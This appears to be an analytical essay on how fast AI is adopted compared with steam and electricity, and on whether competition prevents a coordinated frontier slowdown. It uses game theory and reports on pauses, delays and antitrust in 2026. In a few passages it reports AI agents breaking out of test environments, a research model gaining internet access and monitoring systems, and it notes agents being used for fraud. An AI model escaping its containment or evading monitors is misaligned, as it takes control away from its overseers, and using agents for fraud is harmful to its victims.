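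The delay occurred because Watt's engines worked at low pressure and burned a lot of coal, so water power remained competitive. A horsepower of steam cost a textile mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. Once better boilers made high pressure practical, the cost fell to £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910. Steam and water supplied about equal amounts of Britain's power in 1830, but by 1870 steam supplied nine times as much as water.

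Computers had a faster effect. Crafts calculates that information technology added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever added in Britain. He puts the lag for electricity at about 40 years, half as long as steam's. This pattern is some reason to expect AI to raise productivity sooner than these earlier technologies did, but three technologies are a weak basis for a forecast.

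### Electric motors and the redesigned factory

An American factory first ran machinery on electricity in about 1883. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light, according to David (1990). It took roughly two more decades for motors to supply 50% of factory power.

At first, electric motors changed very little about how a factory worked. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a steam engine turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. Early adopters replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the rest. At a mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. The shafts and belts still turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and the machines still had to stand in rows along the shafts.

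The large gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and change one department without stopping the rest. But David and Wright explain that it didn't pay to scrap a working factory just to do this, so most firms waited until they were building new ones. Electricity also became much cheaper after about 1914.

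Productivity growth in American manufacturing rose sharply in the 1920s. For about three decades, output had grown less than 1% a year faster than inputs of labour and capital, but between 1919 and 1929 the difference was more than 5% a year. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries. David and Wright attribute this partly to electricity and partly to the end of mass immigration from Europe, which raised wages and gave firms another reason to reorganise work.

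The share of factory power that came from electric motors followed an S-curve closely. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% that passes through 5% in 1899 and 50% in 1919 predicts 81% for 1929, and the actual figure was about 78%. A forecaster in 1919 could have made this prediction because motors couldn't supply more than 100% of the power. But the forecaster couldn't have learned from the curve that most of the productivity gains were still to come, even though adoption was half complete.

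Besides workers' resistance to new machinery, political decisions also affected the pace. Electric utilities could attract capital and build regional networks partly because political changes had largely freed them from regulation by towns and cities. Congress's decision to restrict immigration also had an effect. Even electrification, the usual model of a technology that swept through the economy, therefore depended on choices that people could have made differently.

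### The Bass model of adoption

Forecasters often describe the spread of a new product with a model that the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969. It assumes that some people adopt a product independently, while others imitate those who already have it:

new adopters per year = (p + q × N/M) × (M − N)

Here N is the number of adopters so far, and M is the number who will eventually adopt. The first bracket is the rate at which the remaining people adopt. It has a constant part, p, for independent adoption, and a part that grows as the product spreads, where q is the strength of imitation. The second bracket is the number of people who have yet to adopt.

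Suppose 1,000 firms will eventually adopt a product, p is 0.03 and q is 0.38. At the start, firms adopt at a rate of 30 a year. The rate rises to 85 a year when 200 firms have the product and peaks at about 111 when 460 have it. It falls to 67 when 800 have it, because few firms are left to adopt it. If p were zero, total adoption would follow a logistic curve with growth rate q and ceiling M.

A product with a high p starts differently, since many people try it without waiting for anyone else. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently had only 200 million a year later. They attribute the initial burst to curious people who will try any app with enough publicity. ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users by early 2025, so the slowdown didn't mean it was nearing a ceiling.

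M can't exceed the number of people or firms, but it can be much lower, since some firms may never want the product. Use can also keep growing after the number of users levels off. For example, steam's share of British industrial power rose only from 90% in 1870 to 98% in 1907, but the amount of steam power nearly quintupled.

### How many people and firms use AI

The best data on AI use by American firms come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks every two weeks whether a business has used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025, the question was about using AI to produce goods or services. It now covers "any business function", so a firm that uses AI only to draft emails now counts.

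Figures for AI use from before and after the change in the survey question should not be joined into one series. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that around 9% of firms at the start of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and that actual use by the end of June was in line with that. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms were using AI between November and January, based on the new question. Joining these figures would make adoption appear to double in about half a year, but Poleg warns in *Firms using AI* that the jump at the break reflects the change of definition.

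Adoption rose quickly within each series. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that it grew by 68% on the old question in the year to September 2025. On the new question, it rose from 18% around the turn of the year to just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed, citing a working paper by the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis. Firms had forecast this rise almost exactly. In 2023, they had expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by only 14%.

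Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. In the Census Bureau's data for spring 2026, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with less than 20% of those with four or fewer. Since large firms employ so many people, the 18% of firms that used AI accounted for 32% of employment. Use among individuals is higher still. Allen reports that about 41% of people surveyed in November 2025 said they used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, for work.

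Even with data this good, the midpoint of the adoption curve depends on its ceiling. A logistic curve through 18% and 21% reaches its midpoint around spring 2029 if every firm eventually uses AI, but by the end of 2026 if only half ever do. Both dates are rough, because the estimates moved between 17% and 20% within a few months, and a small error in the 18% or 21% figure changes the growth rate considerably. AI adoption among firms could still be early or nearly halfway to its ceiling, depending on how many firms turn out to have a use for it.

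### How much they use it

A firm counts as an adopter if it uses AI once in two weeks, much as the Taftville mill would have counted as electrified. Adoption rates therefore differ greatly from measures of how much AI is used. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, quotes figures showing that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of all work hours.

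People were also slow to use better models. Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after OpenAI first offered reasoning models in ChatGPT, less than 1% of users chose one on any given day. A survey found that most American doctors used AI, but often for work such as transcribing their notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024.

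Revenue is growing much faster than one would expect from these figures. In Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview from early 2026, Amodei says that Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $9–10 billion in 2025. (By "the end of the exponential" he means that models are close to matching human experts, not that progress is about to level off.) He points out that GDP limits this growth. At the same pace, Anthropic's revenue would reach about $100 trillion in 2029, close to the output of the world economy.

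PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* cites an index by the payments company Ramp, in which the top 1% of businesses account for the vast majority of what companies pay AI developers. AI developers' revenue can therefore grow fast even if most firms hardly use AI.

### Effects on productivity

Based on the figures on work hours, if AI made people 25% more productive in the hours when they used it, output per worker in 2024 would have been roughly 0.1–0.9% higher. Spread over the 21 months after ChatGPT's release, the top of this range would be slightly faster growth than steam contributed at its peak, and the bottom would be about a fifth of steam's contribution. But the 25% is an assumption, and people don't necessarily turn the time they save into more output.

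Direct measurements are inconclusive. METR's trials with programmers produced no reliable result for current tools. The Bureau of Economic Analysis compared the reasons early adopters gave for using AI with what later happened in their industries, and found no consistent match. Patel told Amodei that he saw no renaissance of new software, although programmers reported starting many more projects.

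General-purpose technologies usually have a weak effect on productivity at first, so a weak effect from AI is hard to interpret. Wladawsky-Berger (2019) quotes the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, who argue that firms must invest heavily in reorganising production and that official statistics don't count many of these investments. A firm that spends a year redesigning its work around AI may look less productive that year because the redesign hasn't yet increased its output. A disappointing technology would produce the same statistics, so they aren't yet enough to tell whether AI is a general-purpose technology or a disappointing one.

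AI adoption can therefore be at very different stages at once:

| Measure | Latest figure | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a capable chatbot | Open to most people with an internet connection | Late |
| Americans using generative AI for work | About 41%, November 2025 | Middle |
| US firms with at least 250 employees | 37%, spring 2026 | Middle |
| All US firms | Just over 21%, second quarter of 2026 | Early, or middle if many firms never adopt |
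| Share of US work hours | 0.5–3.5%, August 2024 | Early |
| Effect on productivity | No reliable estimate | Probably early |

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that the slow pace of past technologies is a good guide to AI. *Lab vs. Life* quotes their view that AI's transformative effects will take decades. They expect this even if AI keeps improving, because they think a new capability has to pass through several stages before it changes the economy. Developers turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage limits how quickly the economy changes, and a more capable model removes only some of these limits. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, compare the last stage to the electrification of factories.

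They give air traffic control as an example of how slow adaptation can be. It still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the downsides of not modernising it have become obvious. Better technology has been available for decades, so inventing something even better would do little to speed up its modernisation.

Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between deployment and diffusion explains why people can look at the same data and disagree about the speed of adoption. OpenAI can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but diffusion happens only when those people change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster. They think diffusion feels much faster than it is, because people must now decide whether to use each new capability as soon as they hear of it. In the 1990s, people could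 put off deciding whether to use the internet until computers became cheaper.

The comparison with past technologies leads Narayanan and Kapoor away from the idea that nobody can stop AI. They reject technological determinism, the view that a technology develops by its own logic whatever people do. If harm and benefit arise mainly when people deploy AI, then firms, regulators and professions have many opportunities to change its course. But they don't favour stopping frontier development. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they call restrictions on who can have AI brittle because these depend on a single chokepoint, and they prefer to spread defences across society.

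Their case is weakest in relying on technologies that could not help with their own adoption. They acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, but they don't think even this would lead to superintelligence, because the remaining obstacles lie outside the AI systems. However, METR's report on Anthropic makes recursive self-improvement harder to dismiss than it was when they wrote.

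### The case for faster adoption

People can use AI on devices they already own. A manufacturer in 1900 had to buy motors and, to get the full benefit, put up a new building. An office worker in 2026 can start using a new model in a browser within minutes. AI companies need to build expensive data centres, but their customers don't.

AI can also do some of the integration work. Patel argues that AI should be much easier to take on than a new employee, because a model can read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes, and a company that finds one good AI worker can run as many copies as it likes. Employers pay people more than $50 trillion a year in wages, despite the trouble of hiring and training them. If AI were as useful as a person, he thinks, employers would already be rushing to adopt it. He calls diffusion "cope", an excuse people make when models can't do the job.

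Amodei takes a position in between. He describes a fast exponential in capability, followed by another in the spread of AI through the economy. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly. His example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A developer at a large company could install it as easily as one at a start-up, but large companies adopt it many months later because they must first satisfy their lawyers and check its security. A model can rewrite an old program that blocks adoption, but someone has to notice the problem and tell the model to fix it.

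The early figures support Amodei's claim that AI is spreading faster than electricity did. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of factory power 16 years after their first use in a factory. Generative AI may have reached a similar share of American work hours within two years of ChatGPT's release, although work hours and factory power are different measures. The evidence that firms are changing how they work very quickly is much weaker. Patel is probably right that the models' limitations are part of the reason, since even the best models fell short in Epoch AI's test on real work. Those limitations should shrink as models improve, but legal and organisational delays could remain.

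### Halting new models without halting use

A halt to frontier development would not require anyone to give up AI. But Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, writes that many people imagine someone shutting down ChatGPT when they hear about slowing AI down.

Existing models could stay in use because running a model is separate from training it. Training produces a very large file of numbers, and a company can run copies of that file for as long as it has the chips and electricity. The company could also use chips it no longer needed for frontier training to serve more customers.

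Adoption would probably keep rising for years. Most American firms don't use AI yet, and Maya Mikhailov, who runs the software company Savvi AI, told PYMNTS that most business customers "aren't even using the state-of-the-art models". She sells AI to businesses, so she has an interest in predicting more adoption, but her remark fits the survey data. Use can also grow without any advance in capability. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing automatically between faster and slower models, and the use of reasoning models rose dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor say the main improvement was in ease of use.

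A halt would still affect adoption. It would lower M in the Bass model, because some firms need AI to do things that existing models can't, and the curve would level off sooner. Investors who had paid for data centres in the hope of much better models might withdraw, which could make AI services scarcer or more expensive. Mikhailov instead expects a halt to improve the companies' finances, since training costs billions of dollars and selling existing models brings in more money. Nobody has tested either prediction. A short pause would matter much less than a permanent halt.

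The same separation limits what a halt could achieve. Ben Colman, whose company Reality Defender detects AI-generated fakes, told PYMNTS that AI agents can already file a fraudulent insurance claim, forge the supporting documents and pass a voice check on the follow-up call. Criminals could keep using existing models for this after a halt, so governments would still need to regulate how people use AI.

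## Whether competition rules out a slowdown

A halt to frontier development would leave existing models in use, but a company that stopped alone would soon be selling an outdated product. This is the core of the race argument, the usual defence of the premise that nobody can stop AI. On this argument, a company that slows down loses customers, staff and investors to its rivals, and a country loses economic and military power. Companies and countries therefore keep going because they expect to be overtaken if they slow down.

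The argument depends on what each competitor would gain or lose by slowing and on what it expects the others to do, not on where AI is on its S-curve. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, helps show when the argument works.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Suppose two AI developers must each choose whether to slow down or race. The table gives the value of each outcome to the first developer and then to the second, on an arbitrary scale where higher numbers are better.

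| First developer | Second developer | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slows | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Slows | Races | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Races | Slows | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Races | Races | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by racing whatever its rival does. If the rival slows, the developer gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If the rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed. Promises to slow don't help, because a developer that believed its rival's promise would gain by breaking its own.

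A penalty for racing, such as a fine or a lost contract, can change this. If it takes away more than 1 point, slowing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Repetition can also help. Suppose the developers play many rounds, and each slows until the other races, then races for good. A developer that cheats gains 1 point now and loses 1 in every later round, so cheating brings no average gain if the chance of another round is always at least 50%. But this works only if developers can see each other cheat. It also fails if they expect one victory to end the game, as a company might if it thought recursive self-improvement would give the winner a permanent lead.

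In the assurance game, a developer would rather slow together with its rival than race ahead alone. If the rival slows, slowing is worth 4 and racing is worth 3. If the rival races, slowing is worth 1 and racing is worth 2, so the developer should still race. The right choice therefore depends on how much the developer can trust its rival to slow. If p is the chance that the rival slows, slowing is worth 1 + 3p on average and racing is worth 2 + p, so slowing is better when p is above one half. Promises can help here, since neither side gains by breaking a promise that the other keeps.

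Trust is harder to achieve with more competitors. If a single developer that keeps racing can spoil the result, a developer with four rivals needs a better than even chance that all four will slow to justify slowing down itself. If the rivals decide independently, it must think each of them is at least 84% likely to slow.

### How beliefs about risk change the payoffs

The payoffs depend on how dangerous people think racing is. Suppose the developers start with the prisoner's dilemma, but racing might cause a disaster that costs each of them 20 points. If the chance of disaster is 10% whenever anyone races, each developer's expected payoff falls by 2 points in those cases. A lone racer now gets 2, which is less than the 3 it would get by slowing with its rival. If both race, each gets 0, and a developer that slows while the other races gets −1. Each developer now does best by making the same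 choice as its rival, so the prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game.

With these numbers, racing is always the better choice until the perceived chance of disaster passes 5%. At 2%, for example, a lone racer still gets 3.6. If a second racer adds as much danger as the first and the chance per racer is above 5%, slowing is better even if the rival races.

Developers can also disagree about the risk. If one developer puts it at 2%, that developer will race whatever happens. A rival that puts it at 10%, and thinks a second racer adds no danger, then does better by racing too, since it gets 0 instead of −1. One unworried competitor can therefore keep worried ones in the race, which is a good reason to doubt that even sincere warnings from some chief executives will be enough.

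Amodei told CBS News, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, that the chance of something bad happening is very low if developers build AI in the right way and very high if they build it in the wrong way. If the right way includes moving slowly, he has a strong reason to prefer slowing down together with other developers to racing ahead alone, but a developer who thinks it can race safely doesn't have that reason.

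### Whether developers have to race

Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, thinks a race is partly a choice. In *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023), she compares AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by walking carefully, but someone may sprint for fear that a neighbour will sprint first, and the ice may then break under all of them. This is close to an assurance game, and the players can talk to each other, make commitments and change what the others expect.

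Grace also argues that claims of inevitability can be self-fulfilling. In the assurance game, a developer that thinks its rival is 60% likely to slow should slow too. If commentators' claims that nobody ever slows lower its estimate to 40%, it should race. Its rival then sees it racing and concludes that the commentators were right. Her argument is weaker if AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer would then race whatever it expected others to do.

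In both games, slowing together is better than racing together. But some developers may disagree if slowing means stopping completely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives three reasons against stopping or pausing: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first is about competition. Scott Alexander had asked whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. Zvi wants Amodei to answer, and presumes he would still oppose such a pause. If so, Anthropic's refusal to stop is little evidence that competition makes stopping impossible.

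OpenAI made the same two claims in 2023. *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that stopping AI's development forever was neither possible nor desirable. That May, three of OpenAI's leaders said that stopping it would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work, because AI's benefits were enormous, building it got cheaper every year and more and more people were doing so. But Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare* reports that they also called for the leading developers to coordinate, possibly by agreeing to limit how fast capability grows.

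### Letters and promises, from 2023 to July 2026

The first big test of whether competing developers would slow down came in March 2023, when the signatories of an open letter asked for a six-month pause. They wanted it to be public and verifiable, and to include all key actors. No leading developer announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its next large model. Musk signed the letter and launched a rival AI company, now called SpaceXAI, the same year. The letter included no way to check who had stopped, so a developer that paused would have had to trust that the others had too.

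Anthropic's own safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed it to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped this commitment and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This supports the race argument well, because a company that worried more than most about AI risk had promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did, and it withdrew that promise while competition was intense.

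But Anthropic delayed a release during the same months, holding back its Mythos model from February to June. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic could keep developing models during the delay, so it lost sales and standing more than research time.

In June Anthropic also offered to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches, a critical blog by a software developer, dismissed the offer, arguing that some rival would always refuse and Anthropic would never have to keep it. The offer would be worth very little in a prisoner's dilemma. A sincere developer in an assurance game should make exactly this offer, but an insincere one could make it just as easily.

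In July, high-ranking staff of several leading AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, in a statement quoted in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The statement committed no company to anything, so it stopped no work and there was nothing to verify. It is still useful evidence, because the signatories knew the pressure at first hand and concluded that they needed outside help, not that slowing was impossible.

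### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

After its AI agents broke out of their test environments, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

During the pause, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations. It also continued other research and work on customer products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. Rivals didn't pause as a group. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, according to 9to5Mac. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it paused some of its riskier reinforcement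 learning for several weeks, but it had had incidents of its own.

OpenAI also now runs monitoring systems that use about 20% as much computing power as the activity they monitor. A rival that skipped such monitoring could use that computing power for research. The monitoring is therefore a kind of slowdown without a pause, and OpenAI adopted it before anyone had agreed to do the same.

The second pause began around 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, but kept working on security and used teams of AI agents to look for weaknesses in its defences. Anthropic didn't wait for OpenAI, and released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the pause began. It must have been preparing the release for some time, so the timing doesn't show that it was exploiting the pause.

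OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, ending its September pause after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It did not disclose this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For those three weeks, a rival that wanted to match the pause could not have learned from a public announcement that it had ended.

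Outsiders had limited means of checking OpenAI's account. METR and Redwood Research, another evaluator, had examined its internal systems in a pilot review and found several weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI says that it in turn makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies keep to comparable standards, and that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

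These pauses count against the claim that competition makes it impossible for any company to stop. OpenAI stopped part of its most important work twice, though no one had promised to do the same. But it had just lost control of some of its agents, and carrying on could have exposed it to lawsuits, new regulation or a worse accident. A company in that position may gain from pausing for a few weeks whatever its rivals do. The pauses are weaker evidence that OpenAI would stop because of a danger that had not yet materialised, or that it would stop for a year.

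### The statements of 12 September

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei published his first essay on pacing, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed it the same day. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then welcomed "deliberate pacing" in a post, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*.

None of them announced that day that they were stopping a training run. The firmest commitment was Anthropic's promise to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Two days later he said that pacing did not mean stopping. He also said that OpenAI now prepares a safety case, a written argument that the work is safe, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. He accepted that such measures would make progress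 slower than it could be.

The evaluators could eventually provide the trust that an assurance game needs. With access to Anthropic, METR produced a higher estimate of the company's acceleration than Anthropic's public one, which shows how much evaluators can find out. Zvi thinks the companies have still not given evaluators the full access an employee would have, because accommodating them is expensive and inconvenient and the companies have trade secrets to protect. METR's findings at Anthropic also suggest that the September statements had not visibly slowed the industry.

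ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) names competition at home and abroad, the desire for profit and opposition from Trump as the obstacles to putting the agreement into practice. Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, suggests judging AI companies as people judge airlines, by whether they run on time and don't crash. Airlines compete hard and still fly safely, but regulators hold them all to the same safety rules, so an airline that spends money on maintenance doesn't have to hope its rivals will too.

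### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day rule

On 30 November, Amodei announced the clearest voluntary delay so far. Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The delay is therefore better evidence than OpenAI's pauses that a company will slow down before something goes wrong.

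Smaller research projects continued inside Anthropic. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work over the preceding months, mainly from the teams that train and run models, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also put some general releases on hold until it could detect misuse better, but had released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

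Anthropic is also trying out its rule of waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. During the wait, safety and security research may go ahead if Anthropic judges the model safe to use internally. Amodei presents the rule as a first step towards a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

At least one major rival showed no sign of slowing. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to Amodei's proposals. Those releases came before Amodei's essay, so they are weak evidence of how Google will respond to it. OpenAI published its call for shared standards a few hours after the essay and didn't announce a matching delay.

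Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training begins. It concedes that Anthropic mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk, and accepts that the company did move something. The 14-day rule is harder to check because Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research, and the same experiment can serve both safety and usefulness. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

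### Six weeks compared with a competitor's lead

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. They are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Time horizons double about every four months, so in six weeks they grow by a factor of 1.27, about a third of a doubling. The table converts other delays and leads the same way, taking "a few months" as three.

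| Length of time | What it corresponds to | Growth at one doubling per four months |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | OpenAI's September pause | 1.06x |
| 14 days | Anthropic's waiting rule, once | 1.08x |
| 6 weeks | Anthropic's delay | 1.27x |
| 3 months | Lead of one American company over another | 1.7x |
| 6 months | Pause requested in 2023; low estimate of the lead over China | 2.8x |
| 12 months | High estimate of the lead over China | 8x |

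With a six-week delay, a model that would have handled 10-hour tasks would handle tasks of about 8 hours instead. That difference matters little for the safety of the world, but six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Anthropic's actual loss may be smaller, because it kept doing smaller-scale research, or larger, because it moved so many technical staff to other work.

The same arithmetic limits what one country could do alone. Suppose American companies halved their pace while Chinese companies kept theirs. A 6-month lead would disappear in a year and a 12-month lead in two years, leaving the American companies 6 or 12 months behind their original schedule. Using up the whole lead would therefore delay them by the length of the lead. That is at best the low end of the extra year or two Amodei hopes for, and far less than the many years Lifland thinks necessary.

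This calculation assumes that followers can keep up their pace without a leader. Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A follower can copy the leader's published methods, learn from its products and hire its staff, so it may slow down when the leader does. Zvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially when judged by how far China would push the frontier by itself. Catching up is easier than leading, so a country that has always followed may take much longer to overtake the leader than to catch up.

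Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also trail the frontier by a clear margin. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis with a score of 58. Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of two other open-weight models, GLM-5.3 at 45 and Kimi K3 at 44, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. A gap in points on this index doesn't translate directly into months of lead. All three open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so open-weight models and Chinese competition are largely the same problem for anyone who wants to slow frontier development.

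Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a slowdown at the frontier would leave such models in use. It would also give their developers time to catch up. But running a downloaded model doesn't advance the frontier, and training a better one still takes a great deal of computing power.

### What Washington and Beijing want

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has accepted a slowdown. The Associated Press reported that the White House doesn't want to lose the American advantage over China, and that Trump promised on 29 September never to "stifle" AI. The Global Times' attack on Amodei's plan suggests that Beijing would be suspicious of any proposal that preserved an American lead. Beijing has some reason to be suspicious, because Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls that restrict its access to advanced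 chips.

But both governments have taken steps that don't fit well with an all-out race. On the day of his promise, Trump signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies that covers internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei says the accord supports steps similar to the embedded evaluators. Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a regular dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China confirmed the dialogue. Governments can share information about accidents without slowing down, so this is only weak evidence that they would accept limits.

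Amodei argues that rival countries could accept some limits on the speed of AI progress. He compares these limits to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while each country kept its deterrent. If both sides slow from extremely fast to somewhat fast, he says, neither gives up much strategic advantage. Slowing equally would preserve the gap between them, but the country that is behind would be agreeing to stay behind for longer. China might therefore ask for something in return, such as access to chips.

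The American position may also change. Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for new restrictions on AI are growing.

### The antitrust obstacle

If AI companies are in an assurance game, they need to discuss how fast they plan to go, but American antitrust law can make that discussion illegal. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that a court could regard a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, which would risk violating the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection.

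The September statements led four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini to sue Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, on behalf of all paying subscribers. They claim that the chief executives' exchange on 12 September was an illegal agreement, and that slower progress gives customers less for their money. Their claims are unproven, and public support for an essay falls short of a binding deal. But the suit could make executives more careful about what they say to each other.

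The plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down. The law therefore permits a company to slow down alone, when it bears the whole competitive disadvantage, but puts it at legal risk if it first makes sure that its rivals will slow down too. That risk removes the easiest way to raise p in the assurance game.

Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, responded that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established firms would be protecting themselves from new competitors.

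Other current and former officials also doubt that the companies need an exemption. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security. The division's current head has invited AI companies to bring him specific concerns. A 2014 government statement reassures companies that share technical information about cyberattacks, but it doesn't settle whether they may coordinate on the pace of development or the timing of releases, which a slowdown would require. That question was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether such an agreement should count as ordinary safety cooperation.

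Altman says OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before it acts on safety, and he is right about anything a company can do alone. Antitrust law restrains private agreements much more than it restrains governments. If Congress set the same limit for every developer, the companies wouldn't need to agree among themselves.

### Who gains from a slowdown

Critics suspect that the leading companies want a slowdown because they would profit from it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that regulating companies with large legal teams would let them write the rules and keep others out, Freedom Bunker reports. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. A slowdown could indeed be profitable, because companies would spend less on training, sell each model for longer and face less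 pressure to cut prices.

The timing adds to the suspicion. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after its shares began trading, and the shares rose 15.9% that day. Investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster. But a major stock index added the company the same day, which forced some funds to buy its shares, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the announcement.

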